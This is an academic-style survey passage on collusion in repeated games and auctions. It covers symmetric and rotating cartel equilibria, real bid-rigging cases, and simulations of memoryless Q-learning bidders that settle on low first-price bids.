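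The players can reach it with what Wolitzky calls a tolerant grim trigger. After a bad signal, they use a public random draw to decide whether to forgive it or shirk forever. At γ = 0.9 they need to end the partnership after about 22% of bad signals, and it lasts 45 rounds on average. At γ = 0.99 they need to end it after only 2%, and it lasts 495 rounds on average. But more patient players also lose more when the partnership ends, and the average payoff is 1.67 in both cases. An ordinary grim trigger, which ends the partnership at the first bad signal, would yield only about 0.18 at γ = 0.99.

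The size of the loss depends heavily on the quality of the signal. If the bad signal appeared 1% of the time under cooperation and 50% after a deviation, the players would lose only 1/49. If the figures were 40% and 50%, the formula would give a loss of 4, twice what cooperation is worth, so no strongly symmetric equilibrium could sustain any work.

The bound also applies to Ellison's example of two firms and a customer who places no order in one month out of ten. A firm whose rival undercuts it is certain to sell nothing, so l is 10, and undercutting doubles a firm's expected profit, so g equals u. The firms can therefore earn at most 8/9, about 89%, of what they would earn by always charging the monopoly price. With the two-month price war calculated earlier, they earned only about 85%, because the war was longer than necessary. Letting a public random draw decide whether the war runs to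 a second month would raise their profit to the 8/9 maximum.

Pearce and colleagues also distinguish three changes that are equivalent under perfect monitoring: a lower interest rate, shorter periods between decisions and faster reporting of information. The bound suggests why they differ when monitoring is noisy. A lower interest rate doesn't affect l, but if the players judge each other on a day's evidence instead of a month's, each signal may be less informative about what they did. That brings l closer to 1, so the players lose more of their payoff to deterrence. More frequent interaction can therefore make collusion harder, although it is usually listed among the things that make it easier.

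Players can avoid destroying value if their signals show who probably deviated. Wolitzky modifies the partnership so that each player's effort produces a separate signal and the players can pay each other. Whoever has a bad signal pays the other 1/(p−q), where p and q are the probabilities of a good signal for a player who works and for one who shirks. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, the payment is about 3.33, just enough to make working worthwhile. The payments cancel out on average, so sufficiently patient players both get the full 2. But after a bad signal one player pays the other, which strong symmetry rules out.

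The loss can remain even when players are allowed to act differently. With a single shared signal, a bad result is equally strong evidence of shirking by either player. Making player 1 compensate player 2 after each bad signal would encourage player 1 to work, but it would give player 2 a reason to shirk. In that version of the partnership, even asymmetric equilibria based on the public signal can't give both players payoffs close to 2.

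### Private costs and rigid prices

Acting alike also lowers the payoffs players can achieve when their circumstances differ from round to round. *Collusion and Price Rigidity* (Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico, 2004) models firms that each privately learn a new unit cost in every round and see the prices that everyone charged. Each customer buys one unit from the cheapest seller, at any price up to r. An action is a schedule that assigns a price to each possible cost. Strong symmetry requires all firms to use the same schedule, but firms with different costs may still charge different prices.

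The firms would earn most if the one with the lowest cost made every sale at price r. But if firms claim a low cost by charging a low price, those with high costs will be tempted to do the same to win more customers. To deter them, the scheme has to set low prices so low that high-cost firms don't want to charge them, or sometimes follow low prices with a price war. Athey and colleagues show that if lower costs always lead to lower prices, these measures eliminate the entire gain from collusion, so the firms can do no better than playing the static equilibrium in every round.

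Patient firms can often do best by all charging r in every round, whatever their costs. Athey and colleagues prove this for cases where r is high enough, or where the cost distribution meets a technical condition that many standard distributions satisfy. In their example, two firms have costs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each firm expects a profit of 1/6 in the static equilibrium. With the rigid price, each expects (2r−1)/4, or 1/4 when r is 1. If the lower-cost firm always served the whole market at that price, each would expect 1/3, so a quarter of the potential profit is lost because the higher-cost firm makes some of the sales.

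This equilibrium has no price wars, unlike Green and Porter's. With a rigid price, any other price is an obvious deviation, so the firms never have to punish an innocent rival. Firms that are too impatient to sustain one price can use a stepped price schedule, which lets a firm with an unusually low cost cut its price without provoking retaliation. The case for rigidity is weaker when customers buy less at higher prices, although the result still holds if demand is insensitive enough to price.

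This prediction fits some real cartels. Athey and colleagues cite European cartonboard producers who kept their market shares stable and changed their common price only every six months. They suggest that simple symmetric equilibria may describe informal and perhaps tacit collusion, and that the best asymmetric schemes are more plausible for a few well-organised conspirators who communicate. Larionov (2023), in *Full Surplus Extraction from Colluding Bidders*, similarly argues that asymmetric strategies in auctions may be complex enough to need explicit coordination, which the authorities can detect more easily. Neither paper models how players come to coordinate on either kind of equilibrium, so these suggestions remain plausible conjectures.

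Larionov also finds that a seller can defeat symmetric collusion. The seller changes the reserve price (the lowest acceptable bid) from one first-price auction to the next and threatens worse terms if bidders stay away. As the bidders' γ approaches 1, some equilibria give the seller the entire surplus, even though Larionov requires the bidders to collude as effectively as symmetric strategies allow. Larionov acknowledges that the seller might have less power over a more sophisticated cartel.

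### The two auction formats

The auction example has fixed values and, for now, perfect monitoring, so neither noise nor private information makes symmetry costly. The best strongly symmetric arrangement is for both bidders to bid 0.05 until someone deviates and 0.95 ever after. Each earns 0.475 a round by colluding and 0.025 a round after a deviation. In the first-price auction the best deviation is to bid 0.10, which wins for certain and earns 0.90. The formula for the critical discount factor gives

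γ ≥ (0.90 − 0.475)/(0.90 − 0.025) = 17/35, or about 0.486.

In the second-price auction, a bidder who outbids the other still pays 0.05 and earns 0.95, so

γ ≥ (0.95 − 0.475)/(0.95 − 0.025) = 19/37, or about 0.514.

The general formulas follow from measuring payoffs in steps of the bid grid. With m possible bids, colluding earns m/2 steps a round and the static equilibrium earns 1/2. Deviating earns m − 1 steps in the first-price auction and m in the second-price auction. The critical discount factors are therefore (m−2)/(2m−3) and m/(2m−1), as Banchio and Skrzypacz also find.

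| Possible bids (m) | First-price auction | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.467 | 0.529 |
| 19 | 0.486 | 0.514 |
| 99 | 0.497 | 0.503 |

Both thresholds tend to 1/2, the value for two identical sellers who compete on price. They differ only because a deviator in the first-price auction must pay one step more than the collusive bid. That step costs almost nothing when the grid is very fine. In either format, deviating then doubles the bidder's payoff for one round and eliminates nearly all of it afterwards. Banchio and Skrzypacz conclude that symmetric collusion should be slightly easier in the first-price auction, but the difference is negligible when m is large.

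The difference is larger when bidders collude at higher, less profitable bids. If both bid 0.85, each gains only 0.15 from winning, and one bid step is a third of that. The critical discount factor is then 1/3 in the first-price auction and 0.6 in the second-price auction. Colluding at higher bids takes less patience in the first-price auction but more in the second-price auction, where the most profitable pair of bids is also the easiest to sustain.

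All of these thresholds assume that the bidders see each other's bids. Suppose instead that they learn only who won. When both bid 0.05, each wins half the time, but a bidder who secretly bids 0.10 always wins. To deter this, each bidder's future must be worse after winning than after losing. But one bidder wins when the other loses, and in a strongly symmetric equilibrium the two always share the same future, so no punishment can deter both. The bidders therefore can't collude at all, however patient they are.

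## When players take turns or different roles: asymmetric equilibria

Bidders who learn only who won each auction can still collude if winning once makes it harder to win again. Suppose both bid 0.05 in a first-price auction, and the winner must let the other win the next one with a bid of 0.10, after which both return to bidding 0.05. A bidder who secretly bids 0.10 in the first auction wins for certain and earns 0.90, instead of an expected 0.475, but gives up a half chance of winning the next one, worth 0.45. Cheating gains 0.425 now and costs 0.45γ one round later, so it doesn't pay if γ is at least 17/18, or about 0.944.

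In the second auction of each pair, both bidders know who should win. If the wrong one wins, both bid 0.95 forever, which is enough to deter bidders this patient. Each earns about 0.46 a round, compared with 0.475 if they could trust each other to bid 0.05 every time.

Neither bidder finds out whether the other won by luck or by cheating. An honest winner is therefore penalised just as a cheat is, but the penalty benefits the other bidder, so together they lose only the extra 0.05 that the second winner has to bid. Under strong symmetry, the punishment for a suspicious outcome had to hurt everyone, as in Green and Porter's price wars. In an asymmetric equilibrium, players take different actions after some histories, so one player can gain what another loses as a punishment.

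### Moving future profit from one player to another

In the version of Wolitzky's partnership with a separate signal for each player, payments of about 3.33 from whoever had a bad signal deterred shirking. Partners who can't pay each other can use future profit instead. At γ = 0.99, a payment of 3.33 is equivalent to lowering the payer's average payoff from the next round on by about 0.034 and raising the other player's by the same amount. To leave room for these shifts, the partners have to aim for slightly less than the full 2 each.

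*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) proves that this method works in a wide class of games. If the players are patient enough, an equilibrium can give them any feasible payoffs above their minmax payoffs, even though they see only a public signal that imperfectly reflects their actions.

Their central condition is that the signal must help to show who deviated. For any two players, a deviation by one must lead to different probabilities of public outcomes from any deviation by the other. The formal condition extends this to combinations of deviations. The partnership with a single shared signal fails the condition because shirking by either player has the same effect on the signal. The partnership with separate signals meets it because player 1's shirking affects only player 1's signal. Almost every game has actions that meet the condition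 if the signal can take at least as many values as the total number of actions available to any two players. Four possible signal values are therefore enough for two partners who each choose between working and shirking.

The signal must also help distinguish between each player's actions. If it does so only for the actions the players want to sustain, the players can still use the static equilibrium as a threat, and the theorem covers payoffs above that equilibrium. Holding players to their minmax payoffs requires signals that distinguish between a player's actions whatever the others do.

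The loss in average payoff from deterring cheating shrinks here as players become more patient, whereas under strong symmetry it was the same at every γ. A one-round gain makes up only a fraction 1−γ of a player's average payoff, so shifts in future payoffs of about that size are enough to deter cheating. Suppose the players choose their future payoffs from a smooth curve just inside the limit of what is feasible. A short move along the curve almost matches a move along its tangent line, where one player's gain is a fixed multiple of the other's loss. The gap between the curve and the line is proportional to the square of the distance moved, or about (1−γ)². Added up over all future rounds, these small losses reduce the average payoff by an amount proportional to 1−γ, which vanishes as γ approaches 1.

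The proof uses the condition on signals in a lemma. If some system of rewards and punishments deters every player from deviating, and the signal distinguishes between every pair of players, then a system that keeps a weighted sum of their future payoffs fixed can also deter them. Songzi Du pointed out an error in the original proof of this lemma. A later *Erratum* gives a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

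*Perfect public equilibrium when players are patient* (2006) gives a sufficient condition for players to avoid even the small remaining loss and reach the Pareto frontier exactly, where no player could do better without another doing worse. In such an equilibrium, their payoffs stay on the frontier after every history, so they would never all prefer to switch to another equilibrium, although they would during a shared punishment.

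Collusion can also work where the sufficient conditions fail. For example, when only the winner's identity is public, the auction has two possible outcomes, but the bidders have 38 bids between them. A secret high bid by either bidder still makes that bidder win more often, which is all the scheme with γ ≥ 0.944 needs. Green and Porter's firms have a harder problem if they sell identical goods, because an extra unit from any firm lowers the market price by the same amount, so the price doesn't show which firm produced it. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) study a more favourable case, in which firms' prices are secret but the quantities they sell are public.

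### Favours in place of payments

So far, both bidders have valued the object equally, so their joint profit has not depended on who won. If each bidder privately learns a new value before every auction, a bidding ring earns most when the object goes to the member who values it most, but any member can claim to have a high value.

McAfee and McMillan (1990), in *Bidding Rings*, show that what a ring can achieve depends on whether its members can pay each other. A ring that can make payments and keep out new entrants in effect holds its own auction for the object. Exaggerating how much one values the object is then expensive, because the winner has to pay the others. A ring without payments can do no better than submit identical bids and leave the choice of winner to chance. Athey and colleagues' firms charged a single rigid price for much the same reason.

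McAfee and McMillan's result concerns a single auction, and it carries over to rings that use the same rule in every auction. A ring that takes account of who won before can do better. Athey and Bagwell (2001), in *Optimal Collusion with Private Information*, study firms that each privately learn a new cost in every round and see one another's prices. In the most profitable schemes, a firm with a high cost gives up sales to its rival now and can expect a larger market share later. If costs take only a few possible values, the firms will sometimes have equal costs. In those rounds they can repay favours by shifting customers from one firm to the other, which doesn't raise the total cost of production. If γ is above some threshold below 1, they earn as much as if they knew each other's costs.

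With continuously distributed costs or values, ties of this kind practically never happen, and repaying a favour usually means that the wrong firm makes a sale. Aoyagi (2003), in *Bid Rotation and Collusion in Repeated Auctions*, describes a simple scheme for this case. Two bidders report their values to an intermediary before each auction, and the intermediary tells them what to bid. The scheme has two kinds of phase:

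- In the normal phase, the bidder who reports the higher value bids the reserve price, provided the object is worth more than that, and the other stays out.
- After a win, the intermediary may start an adjustment phase that favours the other bidder for a fixed number of auctions. The probability of this rises with the value the winner reported. During the adjustment, the favoured bidder can buy the object at the reserve price whenever it is worth that much to them, and the recent winner can buy it only when the favoured bidder doesn't want it.

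A bidder who exaggerates wins more often but spends more time out of favour. If either bidder disobeys an instruction, both return permanently to the static equilibrium. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a reserve price of zero, this scheme earns the bidders 88.6% of what they would get if the higher-value bidder always won for nothing. Choosing the winner at random earns 75% and the static equilibrium 50%. The scheme works in this example only if γ is about 0.95 or more. With a reserve price of 0.5, the percentages are 94.9 for the scheme, 90.0 for random choice and 79.9 for the static equilibrium, so the scheme's advantage over random choice is smaller.

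Aoyagi also finds that the ring loses less profit when the adjustment phases are more one-sided. For a given joint profit in each phase, a wider gap between the favoured and the unfavoured bidder's profits makes the phase a stronger deterrent, so the ring needs fewer of them. Some loss remains because the favoured bidder often wins an object that the other values more. By contrast, if values take finitely many levels and the bidders communicate, the theorem of Fudenberg and colleagues implies that sufficiently patient bidders have an almost efficient equilibrium. Each bidder's report then depends only on their own value, so the reports act as separate signals.

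Collusion is hardly tacit when bidders talk to an intermediary before every auction, but Aoyagi shows that they can do nearly as well without one in first-price auctions if the auctioneer announces the winning bid. They bid slightly above the reserve price, and slightly more the higher their value is, so the winning bid reveals the winner's value at almost no cost. Skrzypacz and Hopenhayn (2004) assume that bidders see only who won. Even then, with no communication, bidders can earn more by colluding than by choosing a winner at random, though they can't capture the full surplus. The shortfall becomes less severe as the number of bidders grows. Rachmilevitch (2011), in *Endogenous bid rotation*, constructs a scheme that earns two bidders more than plain rotation and needs no communication, payments or public random draw.

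All these schemes rely on the firms' circumstances changing from round to round. Giving a firm with a high cost this month more customers next month is useful only if its cost may have fallen by then. In *Collusion With Persistent Cost Shocks*, Athey and Bagwell (2008) prove that when each firm's cost never changes and the distribution of costs is log-concave (a technical condition that many common distributions meet), patient firms do best by all charging the same price and sharing the market equally in every round.

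Real cartels have used both payments and market division. *A Study of Collusion in First-Price Auctions* (Pesendorfer, 2000) examines school milk contracts in Florida and Texas in the 1980s, where courts convicted firms of rigging bids. The cartel in one state divided the contracts among its members, and the cartel in the other also paid members for not bidding. Pesendorfer shows that both arrangements are almost optimal if there are enough contracts, so a cartel can then evidently do without payments, which are easier for investigators to trace.

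### Bid rotation in the two auction formats

In the auction example, the bidders have no private information to reveal, so they can take turns winning. Under bid rotation, bidder 1 wins in odd rounds and bidder 2 in even rounds. If the wrong bidder wins, both bid 0.95 forever. We assume for now that all bids are public, so any other deviation triggers the same punishment.

In the second-price auction, the bidder whose turn it is bids 0.95 and the other bids 0.05. The winner pays only 0.05 and earns 0.95, the most that anyone can earn in a round. The other bidder can't outbid 0.95 and can at best match it, winning half the time at a price of 0.95. That yields an expected 0.025 now and 0.025 in every later round. Waiting yields 0.95 in the next round and in every second round after that. The bidder therefore waits if

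0.95γ/(1−γ²) ≥ 0.025/(1−γ), or equivalently γ ≥ 1/37, about 0.027.

With m possible bids the threshold is 1/(2m−1), as Banchio and Skrzypacz also find, and it approaches 0 as the grid becomes finer. The high bid protects the winner's turn and costs the winner nothing, because the winner pays the other bidder's bid. In the limit the bidders need no threat, because one bidding 1 and the other bidding 0 is already a static equilibrium.

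At such low discount factors, however, the bidder who goes first gets almost all of the profit. The bidder who goes second earns an average of 0.95γ/(1+γ). At the threshold, this equals the 0.025 that competition would yield, while the bidder who goes first averages 0.925. The auctioneer receives only 0.05 per auction, however the bidders split the profit.

A winner in the first-price auction has to pay the winning bid, so protecting a turn with a bid of 0.95 would use up nearly all the profit. The cheapest way to take turns is for the winner to bid 0.10 and the loser 0.05. But the loser can then bid 0.15, win for certain and earn 0.85. To prevent this, the bidders need

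0.90γ/(1−γ²) ≥ 0.85 + 0.025γ/(1−γ), or equivalently 33γ² + 35γ − 34 ≥ 0,

which holds when γ is at least about 0.615.

Banchio and Skrzypacz give a slightly higher threshold, ½√((10m−11)/(2m−3)) − ½, or 0.631 for 19 bids. They assume the deviator earns 0.90, the profit from winning at 0.10, although a bid of 0.10 would only tie. If bids are public, the correct figure is therefore 0.615. But their figure is right if only the winner's identity is public, which is all they say rotation requires. In that case, a bidder who ties at 0.10 and loses goes unnoticed, so the rotation continues and that bidder wins the next auction as planned. Deviating leads to punishment only when the bidder wins the tie and earns the full 0.90, so that is the deviation the bidders have to deter.

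Both versions approach (√5−1)/2, or about 0.618, as the grid becomes finer. The loser can then take a surplus of almost 1 immediately or wait for one worth γ/(1−γ²) today, and the two are equal when γ² + γ = 1.

Unnoticed ties also make rotation slightly harder to sustain in the second-price auction. When only the winner's identity is public, the condition becomes γ² + 37γ − 2 ≥ 0, which raises the threshold for γ from 0.027 to about 0.054.

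| Arrangement (19 possible bids) | What is public | First-price auction | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly symmetric, both bid 0.05 | All bids | 0.486 | 0.514 |
| Bid rotation | All bids | 0.615 | 0.027 |
| Strongly symmetric, both bid 0.05 | Winner's identity | Impossible | Impossible |
| Bid rotation | Winner's identity | 0.631 | 0.054 |

### Why the two classes rank the formats differently

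Collusion is slightly easier in the first-price auction when bidders act alike, but far easier in the second-price auction when they take turns. In a strongly symmetric arrangement, both bid the same low amount, so neither can use a high bid to keep the other from winning. The formats then differ only in that a deviator pays one bid step more in the first-price auction.

In the first-price auction, the temptation to deviate is roughly twice as large under rotation as when the bidders act alike, because a deviator raises the chance of winning from 0 to 1 instead of from 1/2 to 1. Rotation therefore takes more patience. The bidders can reduce the temptation by rotating at less profitable bids, but this doesn't lower the patience threshold much. It is still about 0.56 even if the winner bids 0.90 and the loser 0.85. In the second-price auction, the winner's high bid removes almost all of the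 temptation without reducing the winner's profit.

*Market Design for AI Algorithms*, a later survey by Banchio and Skrzypacz, adds that rotation tends to be more profitable than strongly symmetric collusion, particularly in second-price auctions. Its example doesn't support this when bids are public. Two bidders who always bid 0.05 share 0.95 a round in either format, while rotation yields 0.95 in the second-price auction and only 0.90 in the first-price auction. Rotation is more profitable when only the winner's identity is public, because strongly symmetric bidders then can't collude.

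A bidding ring in Japan partly overcame the weakness of rotation in first-price auctions. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2024) uses court records from Kumatori, a town where small and mid-sized contractors took turns winning public works contracts. The lowest bid wins a procurement auction, and on large projects the ring feared that a designated loser would undercut the designated winner. It therefore told the losers what to bid but kept the winner's bid secret, and sometimes set it far below theirs. A loser who wanted to cheat had to guess how low to bid, and one who guessed too high was certain to be punished without winning the contract.

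Kawai and colleagues fit a model to the ring's bids and estimate that randomising the winning bid raised its expected profit by as much as 56%. The gain depends on the town publishing every bid. If it published only the winning bid, a cheat who guessed wrong would go unnoticed, like the bidder who ties and loses in the auction example, so randomising would no longer help.

Kawai and colleagues also note that rotation isn't always the best arrangement. In a related model by Ortner and others, a ring whose members act symmetrically with a mediator's help earns more than one whose members take turns. They suggest that the cost of preparing a bid is one reason actual rings rotate, and show that such costs can make rotation optimal for many rounds.

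### Who goes first

The bidders have to know whose turn it is, and in a symmetric auction they have no basis for deciding who should win first. Banchio and Skrzypacz acknowledge that a sceptic may doubt whether bidders could agree, without talking, on who wins the odd rounds and who wins the even ones. They suggest a more realistic version in which both bid the same amount in the first auction, and from then on the winner of each auction lets the other win the next.

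This solves the problem, but the profit the bidders give up depends on what they see. If bids are public, they can each bid 0.05 in the opening auction as long as γ is at least 1/2 in the first-price auction or 19/37 in the second-price auction. This adds a restriction only in the second-price auction, where the rotation itself needs a γ of just 0.027, because the first-price rotation already requires a γ above 1/2. Less patient bidders can still compete at 0.95 in the opening auction and take turns afterwards, which costs them the profit from one auction.

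When only the winner's identity is public, bidders cannot sustain opening bids of 0.05 each, however patient they are. Winning the first auction only moves a bidder one place back in an endless alternation, which costs about half a win, or about 0.43 in the first-price auction at γ = 0.9. Both bidders therefore want to win the opening auction unless the price is high enough to reduce the surplus to about that amount, and the opening bids that work are 0.50 each or 0.55 each. The bidders lose about half the profit from the first auction and collude as planned from the second. Restarting at 0.05 after every pair of auctions avoids this loss, because the loser then gets a whole extra win as compensation, but it requires a higher γ of 0.944.

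Blume and Heidhues (2008), in *Modeling Tacit Collusion in Auctions*, make the objection precise. They define tacit collusion as collusion without communication about strategies, and they study bidders who see only who won past auctions. Bidders have no names at first, so a strategy can't treat them differently until one of them gets a name by winning. Collusion is impossible if strategies never use these names, and even when they do, the lack of communication limits which collusive strategies are available.

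A rule that the last winner yields meets their requirement, because the first auction identifies one bidder as the winner. But both bidders must also expect the winner to yield, and a single win gives them no reason to expect this. A winner who bids to win again might be cheating or might never have thought of taking turns, and a program that keeps no record of past auctions couldn't follow the rule. The Kumatori ring and the milk cartels aren't evidence that bidders can learn to rotate tacitly, because the ring's members coordinated through an intermediary and the cartels' members made agreements. Courts mostly see rings whose members communicated, so court records can't show how often bidders take turns without communicating.

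## Learners without memory in two auction formats

A program that keeps no record of past auctions can't take turns on purpose or carry out a threat. Banchio and Skrzypacz had two such programs bid against each other in both auction formats, a million times per run, to see where the bids would end up. They left out memory because they believed that designing a program to track recent play already guides it towards tacit collusion, and they wanted to know whether simpler programs are a concern too.

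### The learning rule

The programs use Q-learning, which Chris Watkins proposed in 1989. Each bidder stores 19 numbers, one for each possible bid from 0.05 to 0.95. Q(b) is the bidder's estimate of the total discounted profit from bidding b now and the highest-rated bid in every later round.

Before each auction, the program finds the bid with the highest estimate and submits it with probability 1−ε. With probability ε, the exploration rate, it picks one of the 19 bids at random instead. After the auction it learns its own payoff and revises the estimate for the bid it has just made:

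Q(b) ← (1−α)Q(b) + α[payoff + γ max Q].

Here max Q is the highest of the 19 estimates, and the learning rate α determines how far one result moves an estimate. The other 18 estimates do not change.

Banchio and Skrzypacz set α to 0.05 and γ to 0.99. Suppose a bidder's highest estimate in the first-price auction is 35, for a bid of 0.30. If the bidder wins, its payoff is 0.70, and the term in brackets is 0.70 + 0.99 × 35 = 35.35. The new estimate is 0.95 × 35 + 0.05 × 35.35, or 35.0175. If the bidder loses, its payoff is 0 and the estimate falls to 34.9825. When both bidders keep bidding 0.30, each wins half the time, so the increases and decreases cancel out and the estimate stays near 35.

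All 19 estimates start higher than any profit the bidder could earn, which encourages exploration. Each time the program makes a bid, it earns less than the estimate, so the estimate falls and the program moves on to bids it has made less often. It goes through all 19 bids many times before the estimates become realistic, because a loss lowers an estimate of 100 only to 99.95.

A Q-learner is good at finding the best reply to a rival that never changes its bid. If the rival always bids 0.30 in the first-price auction, the correct values are 65 for a bid of 0.35, 64.70 for a bid of 0.30 and 64.35 for any losing bid. These values differ only by the current round's payoff, because future payoffs are worth 64.35 whatever the bidder does now. A high γ therefore gives the bidder no reason to bid less aggressively now in order to earn more later.

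Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that a single Q-learner in an unchanging environment eventually finds the best action. This guarantee does not generally extend to two learners, because each one's payoffs change when the other changes its bids.

### What a learner without memory can't do

Past results still affect a memoryless learner, since a long run of losses lowers its estimates and may lead it to bid differently. But it keeps only one estimate for each bid, so it cannot represent a plan such as "bid 0.05 until the other bidder outbids me, and 0.95 after that", which requires different bids after different histories.

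The learner couldn't detect cheating either. It observes only its own bid and payoff, so a loss at 0.30 lowers the estimate by the same amount whether the rival bid 0.30 and won the tie or bid 0.95.

The learning rule is technically a strategy in the repeated game, since it turns a history of payoffs into a next bid. But the programmer fixed that rule in advance, and the learner never compares it with other rules. A learner that raises its bid after losing does so because the estimate for its old bid has fallen. The higher bid may hurt the rival, but that effect plays no part in the learner's choice of bid.

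### What theory predicts

The learners' γ of 0.99 exceeds every critical discount factor calculated for this auction, so repeated-game theory allows collusion in both formats. If collusion is more likely where the critical discount factor is lower, the factors for strongly symmetric equilibria suggest about the same amount of collusion in both formats, while those for bid rotation suggest far more in the second-price auction.

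One could also argue that players whose bids can't depend on history should play the static equilibrium, with no collusion in either format. Neither argument is a reason to expect collusion only in the first-price auction.

### Low bids in one format only

Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 1,000 simulations of each format. They treated a run as settled once neither bidder's highest-rated bid had changed for 1,000 rounds, and nearly all runs met this test within a million auctions. In the second-price auction, both bidders ended up bidding 0.95, so average revenue was also 0.95. In the first-price auction, average revenue was only 0.24. Each bidder earned about 0.38 a round, which is 79% of the way from the competitive profit of 0.025 to the 0.475 that perfect collusion would yield.

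Bids in the first-price auction varied widely from run to run, but in each run the two bidders ended up bidding the same amount. Banchio and Skrzypacz explain that a bidder who always lost would earn nothing and would eventually discover that a higher bid earned more.

The bidders explored little at random in these runs. The exploration rate started at 0.025 and halved about every 3,500 rounds, so each bidder made only about 125 random bids in the entire run, besides the bids it tried because of its optimistic starting values. The bidders might therefore have stopped experimenting before they discovered that outbidding was profitable.

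To check this, Banchio and Skrzypacz ran each auction for 100 million rounds with a constant exploration rate of 0.001, which gives each bidder about 100,000 random bids. The second-price bidders still bid 0.95 in most rounds, and the first-price bidders still usually bid much less. But the first-price bids never settled. The bidders made the same low bid for a long time, briefly made different bids, and then matched again at that low bid or another one.

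The first-price bids can't settle at a low level because each learner is good at finding best replies. If one bidder stayed at 0.30, the other would eventually learn to bid 0.35. Banchio and Skrzypacz note in their later survey that constant bids can last only if they form a static equilibrium. The low final bids in the million-round runs were therefore stable only because exploration had almost stopped.

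The learning rule also explains why each spell of equal bids can last so long. Suppose both bidders are bidding 0.30 and estimate its value at 35, and one of them estimates the value of bidding 0.35 at 33. Each time that bidder tries 0.35, it wins 0.65 and its estimate for that bid moves a twentieth of the way towards 35.30. It therefore needs about 40 tries before the estimate passes 35 and it switches to the higher bid. At an exploration rate of 0.001, it makes any particular bid at random once every 19,000 rounds on average, so 40 tries take about 760,000 rounds.

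### Why the formats might differ

One possible reason is that bidding high is weakly dominant in the second-price auction, and learners may find dominant strategies more easily. Banchio and Skrzypacz tested this with mixed auctions in which the winner pays a weighted average of the two bids. Both bidders still bid 0.95 in the static equilibrium. But no strategy is dominant if the winner's own bid has any weight in the price, because the best reply to a low bid is then to bid one step higher. When the price depended almost entirely on the losing bid, the learners still always competed. Collusion became gradually more common as the winner's own bid gained weight.

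This shows that competition doesn't require an exactly dominant strategy, but it may still require a nearly dominant one. Suppose the losing bid has a weight of 0.9 and the rival bids 0.20. A bid of 0.25 then wins at a price of 0.205 and a bid of 0.95 wins at 0.275, so bidding far too high costs only 0.07 more. The highest bid is therefore still nearly a best reply to any rival bid.

Another possibility is that first-price bidders have trouble finding a profitable deviation. If both bid 0.35, each expects to earn 0.325. All 12 higher bids earn more in the second-price auction, but only the six from 0.40 to 0.65 do in the first-price auction. Banchio and Skrzypacz removed most of this difference by letting the learners explore only one step up or down from their current best bid, so that one of the two possible experiments was profitable in either format. In 100 simulations of each format,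 the results hardly changed. Second-price bidders reached 0.95 slightly less often, and first-price bids were slightly lower.

Collusion might also be harder to discover in the second-price auction, even if it would last once bidders found it. To test this, Banchio and Skrzypacz started the learners with estimates that favoured bids of 0.40 each. With very little exploration, the bidders never left their starting point. With an initial exploration rate of 0.25, ten times the usual one, the second-price learners abandoned collusion and their bids rose to the competitive level, while the first-price bids stayed collusive, though not always at 0.40.

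### The pull back to low bids

Banchio and Skrzypacz prefer to explain the difference by what happens when the bids are unequal. In both formats the losing bidder has a reason to bid more, but the winner's incentives differ. If the rival bids 0.30, a second-price winner pays 0.30 and earns 0.70 whether it bids 0.35 or 0.95, so its estimates give it no reason to lower its bid. A first-price winner earns 0.65 with a bid of 0.35 but only 0.05 with a bid of 0.95. It gradually learns to win by as little as possible, so the bidders' next equal bids tend to be lower than in the second-price auction.

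They describe a typical cycle as follows:

1. Both bidders make the same low bid until one of them learns that a slightly higher bid earns more and switches to it.
2. The other keeps losing, so its estimates fall and it starts trying different bids. If it outbids the first bidder, the first starts losing and searching in turn.
3. Eventually both happen to choose the same bid, and each wins half the time again.
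4. If this bid is higher than the old one, both learn that it earns less than the old one did. The estimates for the old bid are still high, so both may return to it.

With the numbers used earlier, the estimate is about 35 when both bid 0.30, and about 32.5 when both bid 0.35 for a long time. A bidder whose estimate for 0.30 is still above 32.5 will go back to 0.30. That estimate is out of date, because 0.30 now loses every auction unless the rival also lowers its bid. But if the rival's estimates are out of date in the same way, both may lower their bids at about the same time. Banchio and Skrzypacz found that bids became competitive when the learners had enough information to correct all their estimates after each auction.

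The winner's incentive also helps first-price bidders move away from the competitive bids. Suppose both bid 0.95 and one starts experimenting with 0.50. In the first-price auction, the other can then raise its payoff from 0.05 to 0.45 by lowering its bid to 0.55. In the second-price auction, it earns 0.50 at either bid, so it has no reason to lower its bid.

To test this explanation, Banchio and Skrzypacz gave the learners an artificial push towards low bids. Once play had become steady, each learner sometimes chose the lowest bid whose estimate was within 0.3 of its highest estimate. Bids in both formats then tended to end below the static equilibrium, though the formats still differed. The test shows that a downward push is enough to keep second-price bids low, but not that the first-price winner's incentive is strong enough to do the same, and Banchio and Skrzypacz call the results only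 "highly suggestive". The mixed auctions fit their explanation, since the winner's incentive to bid lower grows with the weight of its own bid, but they also fit the idea that first-price bidders have few profitable deviations to find. The experiment with local exploration counts against that idea.

### Why bids don't fall to 0.05

The learners would earn the most if both stayed at 0.05, but their early bidding is almost random, which makes that bid hard to reach. Against a rival that bids at random in the first-price auction, a bid of 0.05 can win only through a tie, and so wins 2.6% of the time. A bid of 0.50 wins half the time and has the highest expected payoff of all 19 bids, so early play favours the middle of the range. In the second-price auction, the best bid against a random rival is 0.95, which is also the competitive bid.

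Banchio and Skrzypacz tested this by adding seven bids from −0.30 to 0, which could never win. A bid of 0.05 then beat a random rival about 29% of the time, and first-price bidders ended at the lowest bids that could win more often. The extra bids change which bids look good while the learners are still exploring, without changing the static equilibrium or making collusion more profitable.

A minimum price of 0.20 had a similar effect. The static equilibrium is far above 0.20, so in theory the minimum shouldn't matter. In the simulations, it removed the lowest first-price outcomes but didn't raise the others, because bids below the minimum served the same purpose as the negative bids. Second-price revenue stayed at the competitive level.

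### More competition and unequal values

With three learners, first-price bidders colluded less often, and a noticeable share of runs ended at 0.95. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 eliminated these competitive outcomes, although the average bid was still higher than with two bidders. Second-price bidders again competed fully in both cases.

Repeated-game theory suggests the direction of these changes, since collusion is easier with fewer and more patient players, but it doesn't explain the effect of γ here. In the first-price auction, three bidders who see each other's bids can sustain 0.05 each if γ is at least 0.66, and both 0.99 and 0.999 are far above that. For the learners, γ matters because it determines how large the estimates are compared with the payoff from one auction. The percentage by which each loss lowers an estimate is a tenth as large at 0.999 as at 0.99, so old results take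 longer to fade.

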